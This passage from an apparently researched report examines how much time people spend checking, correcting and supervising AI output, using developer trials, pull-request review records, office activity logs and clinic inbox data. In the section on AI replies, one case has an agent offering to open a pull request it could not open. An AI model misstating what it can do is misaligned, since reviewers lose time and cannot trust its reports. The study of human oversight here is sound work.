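The developers tracked their time fairly accurately. On the recorded tasks, the slowdown was 25 percent when measured from video length and 24 percent when measured from the developers' own notes. They made their mistake when comparing each task with a version they had never done. People can therefore log their checking time accurately and still be wrong about whether AI saves them time. Workers who recall their weekly hours in a survey have the same problem and usually have no log.

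A task that takes 100 minutes by hand would take 119 with AI, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 5 of waiting for it. Those 16 minutes are close to the 19 extra, but the match is partly a coincidence, because developers with AI also had to write prompts and were idle for somewhat more of the time, while they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up. The recordings show how developers spent their time, but not how long the same developer would have needed for each part of the same task without AI, so they can't establish how much of the slowdown came from checking.

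Becker and colleagues list the AI's low reliability and the developers' deep familiarity with their projects among the likely causes of the slowdown. Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. A programmer new to a project might have saved time with the same tools, and might also have needed longer to check the results.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

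METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI would have sped up most were missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another submitted tasks but completed none of the ones assigned to be done without AI.

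The problem was already present in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Since people held back tasks of that kind, METR is probably right that its estimates of the speed-up are too low.

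The effect of this selection on checking time is less clear. The missing tasks may be ones that AI does well, which would leave little to correct. But a developer who trusts AI with 20 hours' worth of work gets a lot of code back at once, and reviewing it could take longer than any check in the trial.

### Several agents at once

The second trial had another problem, which affects any study that times people task by task. Some developers told METR that they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long either task had taken. This is more likely when agents run for longer. Most developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave agents only small tasks when working on production software, which one of them said took a minute or less, short enough to wait for. A few let agents run for 15 to 25 minutes, long enough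 to start something else.

Suppose a developer gives one agent a task at 9:00 and a second agent another at 9:05. She switches between them, finishing the first task at 9:50 and the second at 10:00. The tasks were open for 50 and 55 minutes, or 105 minutes in total, but she worked for only an hour. If each task takes 45 minutes by hand, she did 90 minutes' worth of work in 60, but adding up the time the tasks were open would make her appear 17 percent slower with AI.

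Developers in the trials were asked for their active time, which in principle avoids the double counting. However, a developer then has to assign every minute to one task or the other, even those she spent reading the first agent's code while wondering about the second.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring the day as a whole. It covers 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff using the coding agent Claude Code. The analysis divides the day into 10-minute windows and counts each window once if the person typed at least one message in it, however many agents they were using. If the developer in the example typed a message in each of the six windows between 9:00 and 10:00, her total would be 60 minutes.

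An AI model then estimated how long the same work would have taken without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time spent gave time savings factors of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as upper bounds, partly because people use agents for work they would not otherwise have done. The staff member with the highest figure also ran the most agents at once, 2.3 on average, while the other six averaged 1.05 to 1.5. This suggests that trials in which people do one task at a time may understate how much time AI can save.

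The windows work much less well for timing checks. If a developer reads code for 25 minutes without typing, one or two windows can go uncounted, while a one-word reply adds ten minutes. The method also doesn't distinguish an instruction from a correction. It mainly shows that a daily total can still be measured when people move to several agents, even when time per task can't. Verification elasticity needs only total checking time and total output, so it can be calculated without splitting a minute between two tasks. Calculating minutes per item requires that split, and therefore a rule for dividing time between simultaneous activities.

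### Watching an agent and reviewing its work

METR's trial had no separate label for time spent watching an agent, so that time could be counted as waiting. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) separates the two main ways of attending to an agent. "Monitor agent execution" means watching while the agent reads files, edits them or runs commands. "Review agent output" means inspecting its changes before accepting or rejecting them. Here, the first counts as supervising and the second as checking.

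These are two of fourteen states that together cover every moment of a session. After settling the definitions, two researchers independently labelled the same 20 percent of the video, reached an agreement (alpha) of 0.80, and divided the rest between them. The video is one part of a method called "Say, Do, Understand", which also covers what developers write to the agent and what they can explain afterwards.

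Ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 to add features to a golf application they had never seen. They had up to two and a quarter hours to pass 136 ready-made tests. Qiao and colleagues divided them by whether they passed more tests than the median and whether they explained their work better than the median.

| Tests passed | Explanation | Developers | Prompts asking the agent to check its work | Time spent monitoring the agent | Own command-line testing |
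|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Good | 4 | about 17% | 24.7% | Second most |
| Many | Poor | 1 | 29.5% | 11.7% | Among the two lowest |
| Few | Good | 1 | 6.5% | 38.0% | Most |
| Few | Poor | 4 | 20.0% | 11.3% | Among the two lowest |

The ten developers spent an average of about 19 percent of their time monitoring. In a full-length session, monitoring time ranges from 15 to 51 minutes depending on the group. A study that recorded only how long people spent reviewing finished output would miss this time.

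The two groups that most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time running tests themselves. People who delegate checking to the agent may feel less need to do it themselves. The evidence for this is weak because two of the four groups consist of one person each. Without those two people, the comparison is between a group that asked for checks in 17 percent of its prompts and one that did so in 20 percent. The averages also don't show whether a developer skipped a test because the agent had just run it.

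One developer passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, remarking, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The tests showed that the code worked, at least for the behaviour they covered. In most jobs nobody supplies 112 tests in advance, so working this way would leave far more unchecked.

Time spent correcting an agent is hard to identify in these recordings. Developers now often correct an agent by telling it what to change, and that time is counted as prompt writing, along with the time spent on the original instructions. In one group, with few tests passed and a good explanation, 42 percent of prompts gave feedback or redirected the agent. To separate correcting from specifying, researchers would have to match each prompt with the time it took to write, which Qiao and colleagues leave to future work.

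The three studies therefore measure different things under similar names.

| | Mozannar and colleagues | Becker and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Copilot suggestions, 2022 | Mostly Cursor, 2025 | Copilot agent, 2026 |
| Labeller | The programmer | Paid labellers | Two researchers |
| Video analysed | About 4 hours | 84 hours | Up to 22.5 hours |
| Checking | 22.4% | Within the 9%, without testing | Several separate states |
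| Correcting | About 12% | Within the 9% | Mixed with prompting and coding |
| Supervising | No label | No separate label | About 19% |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that checking and correcting fell from 34 percent of working time in 2022 to 9 percent in 2025. The programmers in 2022 worked on short set tasks with suggestions appearing constantly, and could label their own thoughts. The developers in 2025 did longer tasks on projects they knew well, and chose not to use AI in about one in six of the recordings where they were allowed to.

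### Visible activity and attention

Qiao and colleagues warn that monitoring time may overstate attention, because a labeller who sees an agent's progress on the screen cannot tell whether the developer is watching it or looking at a phone. The time labelled as viewing code may understate how long people spend reading, because they can read without touching the mouse.

People may also work differently when they know someone will watch the video. Several developers in METR's first trial said that taking part had sometimes led them to overuse AI. Participants may check the AI's work more carefully because they are being watched, or less carefully because nobody will ever run into an error in an invented task.

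Eye tracking measures attention more directly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 practitioners review four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. Human developers had written all the code, but some passages carried a label attributing them to an AI tool for some participants and not for others. An eye tracker took 60 readings a second, from which the researchers calculated how long each person's eyes rested on a passage and how far they jumped between resting points.

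The label made little difference to review time for passages that took less than about 20 seconds. It added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, for a more complex 25-line passage. The code was identical, so the extra time came from what the reviewers expected of AI. Such expectations may also explain some of the difference in time between checking AI work and checking human work, in which case that part could persist even if the AI's code became as good as a colleague's.

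The label did not change the length of the eye jumps. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of line-by-line reading, and conclude that reviewers spent more time on code with the label without being more thorough. The data do not establish this, because a reviewer who stares at one condition until its logic is clear is being thorough, whatever the length of the next jump. The files contained planted faults, and measuring how many the reviewers found could have helped to settle the question, but the researchers did not do this.

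The experiment required controlled lighting and a dedicated eye tracker. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source prototype that needs only a webcam. The prototype uses the camera image to estimate where in the code someone is looking and for how long, and saves these estimates with the text on the screen. Combined with a screen recording, these estimates could help show how much of the time labelled as monitoring an agent the developer spent looking at the agent's work.

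## Review records from software development

The software programmers use to review each other's work keeps records of millions of pull requests, and nobody has to watch or label them. Screen recordings can show how people spend their minutes, but only for a few dozen people at a time. Review records show when someone opened, commented on, approved or merged a request, but rarely how long anyone spent reading it.

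### Events and durations

Each event has a time stamp, so any two events give a duration. The names for these durations vary, but the definitions in LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) are typical. LinearB sells software for tracking engineering teams.

Suppose a coding agent opens a pull request at 10:00 on Monday. A reviewer reads it for 12 minutes and posts a comment at 15:00, and the agent changes the code by 15:20. On Tuesday the reviewer looks again for 8 minutes and approves the request at 11:00. A colleague merges it at 14:00.

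| Duration | From | To | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup time | Opening | Start of review, in practice the first comment | 5 hours |
| Approve time | First comment | First approval | 20 hours |
| Merge time | First approval | Merge | 3 hours |
| Review time | First comment | Merge | 23 hours |
| Time to merge | Opening | Merge | 28 hours |
| Attention time | No event marks it | No event marks it | 20 minutes |

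The reviewer spent a little over 1 percent of the 28 hours reading. The first 12 minutes of reading count as pickup time, because the record includes the time of the comment but not when the reviewer opened the page. Review time includes only the other 8 minutes of reading, plus the time the author takes to respond, so it is shorter when the author answers comments quickly, even if nobody reads less.

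Very short durations can mislead too. In the data behind *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, 28.3 percent of 33,707 agent-written requests merged within a minute of opening. The median request in this group changed 68 lines, which hardly anyone could check in that time. A developer may have read the code in the agent's own window before opening the request, in which case the record starts after the checking is done. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote about 98 percent of these merged requests and 65 percent of all the requests, so the way people use this one tool probably explains most of the very short durations.

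Review durations also depend heavily on the team. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained models on what a reviewer can see when a pull request opens, such as its size, description and project. The models predicted well whether a request would merge, but explained only a modest part of the variation in time to merge and number of comments. Pansuriya and colleagues suggest that reviewers' availability and each team's habits account for much of the rest. A merge may therefore be slow because the reviewer was unavailable, even if the code was easy to check.

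### Company records as AI use grew

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers about two years of telemetry from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros AI compared the two quarters in which the fewest developers used AI tools with the two in which the most did.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Average time in review | +199.6% |
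| Median time to first review | +156.6% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Comments per pull request | +25% |
| Average length of a comment | +22.7% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |

The median time in review was 5.4 times as long. This is elapsed time, measured mostly with work-tracking tools such as Jira, which count a task as "in review" for as long as it has that status. Faros AI concludes that reviewers are working harder to fix code that wasn't ready for them. That may be true, but the average time that tasks spent "in progress", before review, rose by 225 percent, more than the average time in review. A shortage of reviewers alone would not slow the earlier stage that much. Developers also handled 67 percent more pull requests per day, so part of the delay at both stages probably comes from people starting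 more work than they can finish at once.

Comments are a slightly better measure of attention, since someone usually has to read code to comment on it. Comments per request rose by 25 percent while changed lines per request rose by 51.3 percent, so comments per changed line fell by about 17 percent (1.25 ÷ 1.513 = 0.83). The comments also got longer, so the number of comment words per changed line stayed almost the same.

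These figures include comments by AI reviewers, which checked a quarter of the pull requests, up from none in Faros AI's previous report. If AI wrote one in five comments in the quarters when AI use was highest, people wrote as many comments per pull request as before and 34 percent fewer per changed line. AI's true share could be higher, since in the public projects described below, AI wrote more than half of the review comments even on pull requests by humans.

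The same data give a rough estimate of verification elasticity, but the estimate depends almost entirely on the measure used. Merged lines per developer rose by about 76 percent because there were more requests and they were larger on average.

| Stand-in for verification time | Change per developer | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Total time in review | +248% | 2.2 |
| All review comments | +45% | 0.66 |
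| Human comments, if AI wrote one in five | +16% | 0.27 |

Multiplying averages like this is inexact, and none of the three rows measures attention. Still, someone who used time in review would conclude that checking grew more than twice as fast as output in percentage terms, while someone who counted comments would conclude that it grew more slowly than output.

The 31.3 percent increase in merges without review is also hard to interpret. Faros AI doesn't give the starting level, so the share could have risen from 5 to 6.6 percent or from 50 to 66 percent. If the figure refers to the number of such merges and not their share, the share rose by only about 13 percent, because developers merged more requests overall. But a request that only an AI reviewer has checked counts as reviewed, so merges without human review probably rose by more than the published figure.

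Faros AI sells the software that collects these data, so it benefits when companies worry about problems the data might reveal. The larger problem is that AI use grew over the two years, so a team's quarters of lowest use are mostly its earlier ones. Anything else that changed over that time, such as layoffs or a reorganisation, would look like an effect of AI. The report has no comparison with teams whose AI use stayed flat, which would have helped. Faros AI also left out measures with no statistically significant link to AI use, so the published list overstates how much changed.

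Faros AI's 2025 report, which covered different teams, found that merged pull requests per developer grew by 98 percent and their size grew by 154 percent. Both sets of figures show growth, but they differ too much to treat either as a general rate.

### Requests that nobody picks up

LinearB compares pull requests from the same period, which avoids some of the problems with calendar time. Its data cover 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams. It distinguishes "agentic" requests, which an AI agent writes and opens, from "AI-assisted" ones, which a developer writes with AI help. The times below are 75th percentiles, so a quarter of requests took longer.

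| Type of pull request | Median size | 75th percentile size | Pickup time | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 89 lines | 293 lines | 17.6 hours | 6.4 hours |
| AI-assisted | 96 lines | 408 lines | 8.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Unassisted | 26 lines | 157 lines | 3.4 hours | 4.2 hours |

Agentic requests waited about five times as long as unassisted ones for a reviewer. LinearB suggests that reviewers hesitate over large and unfamiliar changes, but also that many agentic requests deal with minor tasks and have no human owner pressing for a decision. If the second explanation is right, the wait reflects low priority and is a poor measure of how hard the code is to check.

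Reviewers may also look briefly at a request during the wait without leaving a record. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners about when an AI-written request deserves a review. Respondents wanted a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. Without these, they were more likely to put the request off, pass it to someone else or reject it. If a reviewer takes three minutes to decide to leave a request for tomorrow, those minutes are verification time, but the record shows only that the request is still waiting.

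AI-assisted pull requests were the largest and had the shortest review time. Developers who use AI may answer comments faster because the AI makes the requested changes in minutes. Superficial reading could also produce these figures, and some of the engineering leaders LinearB surveyed complained of rubber-stamping. LinearB's *Engineering benchmarks and research*, a page that explains the data, concludes that the largest changes get the least review, but elapsed time alone doesn't show this. LinearB sells AI code review and tools for routing pull requests, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

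Review time also leaves out requests that never merge. Only 32.7 percent of agentic requests merged within 30 days, compared with 84.4 percent of those written by hand. If reviewers read the unmerged requests before rejecting or forgetting them, that time should count toward verifying the ones that merged. If nobody opened them, they took no time to check, and the low merge rate is weak evidence about the quality of the code.

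### How much agent-written code gets a review

Public projects let outside researchers examine the same events without relying on a vendor. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. They counted who reviewed each request in projects with at least 100 stars, which are roughly like bookmarks. They also compared agent-written with human-written requests in projects for which they had both.

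| Recorded review | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Humans and AI reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Humans only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Across all projects, 20,621 of the 33,596 agent-written requests had no recorded review, and only 5,350 had any from a human. In projects with both agent-written and human-written requests, humans reviewed almost the same share of each. In the remaining projects, about 74 percent of agent-written requests had no recorded review and 10 percent had any from a human. The low overall rate of human review therefore comes largely from the kind of project that uses agents, which may include many with a single maintainer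 and nobody else to review the code.

Duma and colleagues count a request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read the code closely before approving it. Their method can also overcount reviews, since it treats a comment that just says "thanks" as human review.

Whether code came from an agent or a person made more difference to what people wrote in review than to how often they took part. In projects that received code from both, 26 percent of human comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent on people's code. Many of these instructions are corrections or supervision, so using the number of comments to measure checking mixes it with other parts of verification time.

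*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests in 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12 percent, slightly below the roughly 14 percent for human-written requests. People seem to have become more careful about reviewing agents' code, or at least about recording that they looked at it.

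In projects that merged some requests without review, 69 percent of agent-written requests that changed tests went unreviewed, compared with 41 percent for restructuring and 25 percent for bug fixes. For human-written requests, the share ranged only from 8 to 14 percent. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that projects save their checking for riskier changes. But leaving tests unreviewed can also be risky, because reviewers often rely on those tests when they approve other code.

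Public projects show the opposite trend from the company that He and colleagues studied, where human review became less common as the number of requests per reviewer grew. This may be because a public project can let requests pile up or close them unread, while a company that wants to release its product sooner may prefer to skip reviews, but neither study tests this explanation.

### Why the studies disagree

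Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written pull requests merged faster than human-written ones in every month. From May 2025 to early 2026, the median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours for agent-written requests, and from about five hours to eight for human-written ones. LinearB, by contrast, found that agent-written requests wait far longer than human-written ones.

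Both can be right, partly because they report different points in the distribution. Suppose six of ten agent-written requests merge within ten minutes and four wait 20 hours, while ten human-written requests take five hours each. The median is then at most ten minutes for the agents' requests and five hours for the human ones, but at the 75th percentile the agents' requests take four times as long. The large share of instant merges in AIDev suggests that agents' requests split into two groups like this. LinearB also reports pickup and review times separately, and in companies an agent is more likely to open requests that nobody is waiting for.

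Several differences affect coverage:

- **Dates.** The AIDev data end in mid-2025. At that time Agarwal and colleagues also found that more than half of merged agent-written requests had no human review, so their results and those of Duma and colleagues are closer than they first appear.
- **Weighting.** A rate that counts every request equally reflects the busiest projects. When Agarwal and colleagues averaged across projects and over the whole period, 34.5 percent of agent-written requests merged without human review, far more than the 12 percent at the end.
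- **Authorship.** Faros AI reports that agents opened fewer than 1 percent of the requests in its data. Its results are therefore about code that people submit with AI help, which the public studies usually count as human-written.

The hardest choice is whether to count the person who set the agent to work as the author or as a reviewer. Averaged across projects, that person was the only human involved in 40.1 percent of agent-written requests, and at least one other person was involved in another 25.4 percent. If the person who set the agent to work counts as a reviewer, someone independent looked at 65.5 percent of agent-written requests, compared with 48 percent of human-written ones. If that person counts as the author, the figure for agent-written requests drops to 25.4 percent, below the figure for human-written ones.

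A reviewer's work counts toward the time measurement whether or not the reviewer gave the AI its instructions. The difference matters more for catching errors, because the person who gave an instruction may share the misunderstanding that led to the mistake. A second reader would be more likely to notice it.

### Longer waits, fewer comments

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later halves of the review records of 400 people in AIDev, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Between the two halves, the median time from opening to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments attached to particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the first and last tenth of the reviewers' histories.

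Yu and colleagues argue that these reviewers had got used to agents' code and were examining it less, although elapsed time, if taken as a measure of attention, would suggest that they had become more than three times as thorough. The requests had not become smaller. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, because approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell over the same months.

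A simpler explanation would be that the agents improved. Better code needs fewer comments and earns more approvals, even from a reviewer who reads every line. Yu and colleagues reply that careful reviewers would have kept commenting as much as before, but this assumes that there was still as much to comment on. Reviewers whose approval rate stayed about the same also wrote about as many comments as before. The fall in comments was concentrated among reviewers who approved more, as it would be under either explanation. Deciding between the two would require a measure of the faults that reviewers missed, which the data don't include.

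*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also used AIDev data to test another consequence of habituation. If reviewers were losing interest, their comments should have shifted towards low-effort wording before approvals rose. Approvals rose with experience, but the wording did not change as expected. This somewhat weakens the case for habituation, although bored reviewers may stop commenting altogether, leaving no wording to analyse.

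These results are also compatible with the growing coverage that Agarwal and colleagues found, because a larger share of requests can receive a review while each review becomes less thorough. However, Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, and nobody has followed the same reviewers through the later period.

### AI replies and AI reviewers

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 public projects. Conversations had 11.8 percent more rounds when humans reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code, which looks like more work for the reviewer. Some of the extra rounds were wasteful. In one conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, and the reviewer had to ask where it was before learning that the agent couldn't open one.

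A "round" here is one comment, and the AI agent's replies count. Conversations about human-written code averaged about 1.76 comments, and those about AI-written code averaged about 1.97. An AI agent replied at least once in two thirds of the conversations about AI-written code, which leaves at most about 1.3 human comments per conversation. People therefore wrote fewer comments per conversation about AI-written code, partly because a human author's replies count as human comments and an agent's don't. Reviewers may do as much work on AI-written code as on human-written code, or more, but the total can't show whether they do.

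The sample also omits the easiest cases, because a request that a reviewer approves without line comments creates no conversation. The 11.8 percent therefore applies only to requests that someone commented on. It is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that half of agent-written requests receive no review comments, compared with 38 percent of human-written ones. Humans reviewing agents' code also account for only 6,519 of the conversations in the sample, or 2.3 percent.

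AI reviewers started 56 percent of the conversations. They could reduce verification time by catching errors before a person reviews the code, but their comments are also AI output that someone has to check. Zhong and colleagues counted how many specific code suggestions developers adopted.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Adoption rate | 56.5% | 16.6% |
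| Adopted, approximately | 14,500 | 14,600 |
| Not adopted per suggestion adopted | 0.8 | 5.0 |

AI and human reviewers produced almost the same number of adopted suggestions, but developers had to judge more than three times as many suggestions from the AI reviewers. If judging a suggestion takes 30 seconds, developers spend 3 minutes judging for each AI suggestion they adopt and about 53 seconds for each human one. The AI suggestions may still save human time overall, since human reviewers also had to spend time finding the problems and writing the suggestions.

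It is also unclear whether anyone judged the rest. More than 85 percent of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment. Some authors will have fixed the problem without replying, and others will have ignored the comment. An organisation that counts these requests as reviewed may therefore be including some where no person read the AI's comment.

### Who does the extra reviewing

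A team average can hide a heavy review load on a few people. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey describe what 1,110 Google engineers wrote about AI tools in a 2025 survey. One theme was that an author can now produce a large change quickly, while the reviewer still has to go through every line. The reviewer may then spend the time that the author saves.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for this shift in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. GitHub Copilot appeared as a preview in June 2021 and officially supported only some programming languages. Xu and colleagues compared how projects in those languages and projects in other languages changed over the same months. This removes trends that affected both groups, which the before-and-after comparison by Faros AI can't do, but it assumes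 that the two groups would have changed in parallel without Copilot.

Among the less active contributors, those who had previously contributed least made 43.5 percent more commits (saved sets of changes) and 17.7 percent more pull requests. Core developers, the experienced people who maintain a project, did 6.5 percent more reviewing and made 19 percent fewer commits of their own. Pull requests also needed 2.4 percent more rework before they were merged.

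Reviewing probably doesn't explain the whole fall in commits. A core developer who used to make 50 commits and do 20 reviews a month would now make about 40 commits and do 21 reviews. One extra review could account for ten fewer commits only if reviews in general had become much longer, and a count of reviews doesn't measure their length. Core developers may also have left some of the coding to newcomers, or spent time on discussions that don't count as reviews.

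Agents that write whole pull requests could add much more reviewing work than the early Copilot did, or less if projects refuse them. The 6.5 percent figure is therefore better evidence that this work can shift to experienced people than of how much shifts today.

### Timing attention with logs

Researchers have so far used records of decisions and comments. A review tool could also log when someone opens a file, scrolls or clicks, and Meta has tracked how long reviewers look at a change, a measure it calls "Eyeball Time". Converting logged events into minutes requires a rule for counting the gaps between them.

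Suppose a reviewer opens a pull request at 14:00, scrolls at 14:02, opens a second file at 14:03, scrolls again at 14:40 and comments at 14:45. The request was open for 45 minutes. Ignoring gaps longer than five minutes gives a review time of 8 minutes, while counting the first five minutes of each longer gap gives 13. During the 37-minute gap, the reviewer may have taken a phone call, or may have been running the code in another program, which is often the most useful part of the check but would not appear in a log limited to the review page.

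A measure based on pull request records would also miss most supervision, which happens before the pull request exists. Coding agents can log when a person approves a command, refuses one or interrupts the run, but these events are a poor guide to how long anyone watched. A developer who approves 40 commands may be pressing the same key each time without reading. One who lets the agent run without asking for permission leaves no approvals in the log, even if she follows every step on the screen.

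## Activity logs from offices, clinics and translators

Few jobs outside programming produce anything like a pull request, which records when work was opened, approved and merged. But office workers, doctors and translators still leave time stamps when they switch applications, open a message or press a key. How much we can learn about checking from these time stamps depends mostly on whether the software treats the AI's draft as a separate item that someone can open, change and accept.

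### Time in office applications

ActivTrak sells software that tracks how employees use applications and websites. Its *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) follows 10,584 people at 376 companies for 180 days before and after they adopted AI tools. Afterwards they spent 104 percent more time on email, 145 percent more on chat and 94 percent more in business management tools. Every category of work took at least 27 percent more time, according to ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026). The company called the data "unambiguous" and concluded that "AI does not reduce workloads," as quoted in Burleigh's *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees* (2026).

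Something other than extra work probably explains much of the increase, though. The average workday in ActivTrak's records for 2025 lasted 8 hours 44 minutes. If every part of such a day grew by at least 27 percent, it would last more than 11 hours. But ActivTrak found that the workday had shrunk by 2 percent since 2023, while the share of employees using AI rose from 53 to 80 percent. People may have moved work into applications that the software tracks, for example, or may have been new to their jobs during the "before" period.

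ActivTrak's figures on focused time are more useful because they also cover people who did not use AI. AI users' daily focused time fell by 9 percent, or 23 minutes, while non-users' hardly changed. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that AI caused the fall.

None of these categories isolates checking. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, spends ten minutes comparing the summary with the contract in Word, and emails a colleague about a doubtful clause. The log shows ten minutes of word processing and an email, just as it would if she had been writing. Time in the AI tool doesn't include the check. More than half of the employees in ActivTrak's data spend less than 1 percent of their hours, or about five minutes a day, in AI tools, but they could be spending much longer checking the results elsewhere.

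In *Moving Beyond the Hype*, Altemus (2026) measures "dwell time" in a later ActivTrak analysis of 120,620 people. This is active time inside an AI application, so it combines writing prompts with reading answers. The heaviest users had an average workday of 6 hours 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for people who used AI for individual tasks. Altemus interprets the shorter day as a sign of efficiency. This may be right, but the heaviest users may also have different jobs, and skipping checks would shorten the day too.

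Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Digital Fragmentation and Generative AI Use Across 103 Million Application Events*, have finer data, a second-by-second record of application use by 1,017 employees at eight organisations. They study fragmentation, meaning how much people switch between applications. Day-to-day changes within the same person account for 44.6 percent of the variation, lasting differences between people for 35.8 percent, and differences between organisations for 19.6 percent. Anyone using such logs to study checking would therefore need many days from each employee, because a single day could be unusual for that person.

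Employees tended to use generative AI on their more fragmented days, but after using it they worked in fewer applications, for longer at a time and in a more predictable order. Vaid and Whillans suggest that AI may help structure fragmented work. This is weak evidence about checking, since a long stretch in one document could mean that someone is reading the AI's draft closely or adding to it without reading it. Comparing a draft with its sources usually requires switching between windows, so careful checking might look like fragmented work.

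### The Copilot trial

A randomised trial of 7,137 workers at 66 firms gives a more reliable estimate of how AI changes office time. Some of them got access to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant inside Outlook, Teams and Word. Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week in Outlook, Microsoft's email program. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours. Regular users saved about 3.6 hours a week each if the whole effect came from them, and less if occasional users also saved time.

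Workers spent less time on email but answered about as many conversations as before, so the saving doesn't seem to come from answering less email. Time in meetings and in Word did not change significantly, and workers completed about as many documents as before.

To measure "time in Outlook", the researchers treated emails opened less than 15 minutes apart as one session and counted the time in between. Suppose a worker opens an email for one minute at 9:00, 9:10, 9:20 and 9:30. Her measured time is 31 minutes. If a Copilot summary lets her skip the two middle emails, the remaining two are half an hour apart and her measured time is only 2 minutes. Measured time falls by 29 minutes, although she saved only 2 minutes of reading.

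The results suggest that this happened to some extent. Workers with access opened about 7 fewer emails a week out of 158, a fall of 5 percent, while their Outlook time fell by 11 percent. The reduction in time comes to more than ten minutes for each email they no longer opened. Faster writing could account for part of the difference, but workers also grouped their email into fewer sessions, which reduces measured time even if they read no faster.

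The records contained nothing about the content of the emails, so they don't show checking either. When a worker opens the original conversation to verify a Copilot summary, that counts as email time, just as it would if she had never used the summary. The 1.3 hours may include both reading that people no longer needed to do and checks they skipped but should have made.

### Timing replies to patients

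Clinics have better records. An electronic health record is the software in which clinicians write notes, order tests and answer patients' messages, and it logs many of their clicks. In 2023, several hospitals began to use a feature that sends a patient's message to a language model and displays a draft reply, usually within a minute. The clinician then clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". The click divides the work into two periods:

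read time = from selecting the message to starting a reply

reply time = from starting the reply to sending it.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, used these events to time 10,679 replies at UC San Diego Health. Of the 52 physicians who volunteered, 25 were randomly assigned to get the AI drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments never got the drafts, which helped separate the drafts' effect from other changes over the same weeks.

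*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) covers 162 clinicians at Stanford, including nurses and pharmacists. The researchers compared five weeks with AI-drafted replies to an earlier five weeks without them and had no separate control group.

| | Tai-Seale and colleagues | Garcia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Read time before drafts | Median of about 26 seconds | Mean of 113 seconds |
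| Change in read time | +21.8% | +6.7 seconds, not significant |
| Reply time before drafts | Median of about 70 seconds | Mean of 147 seconds |
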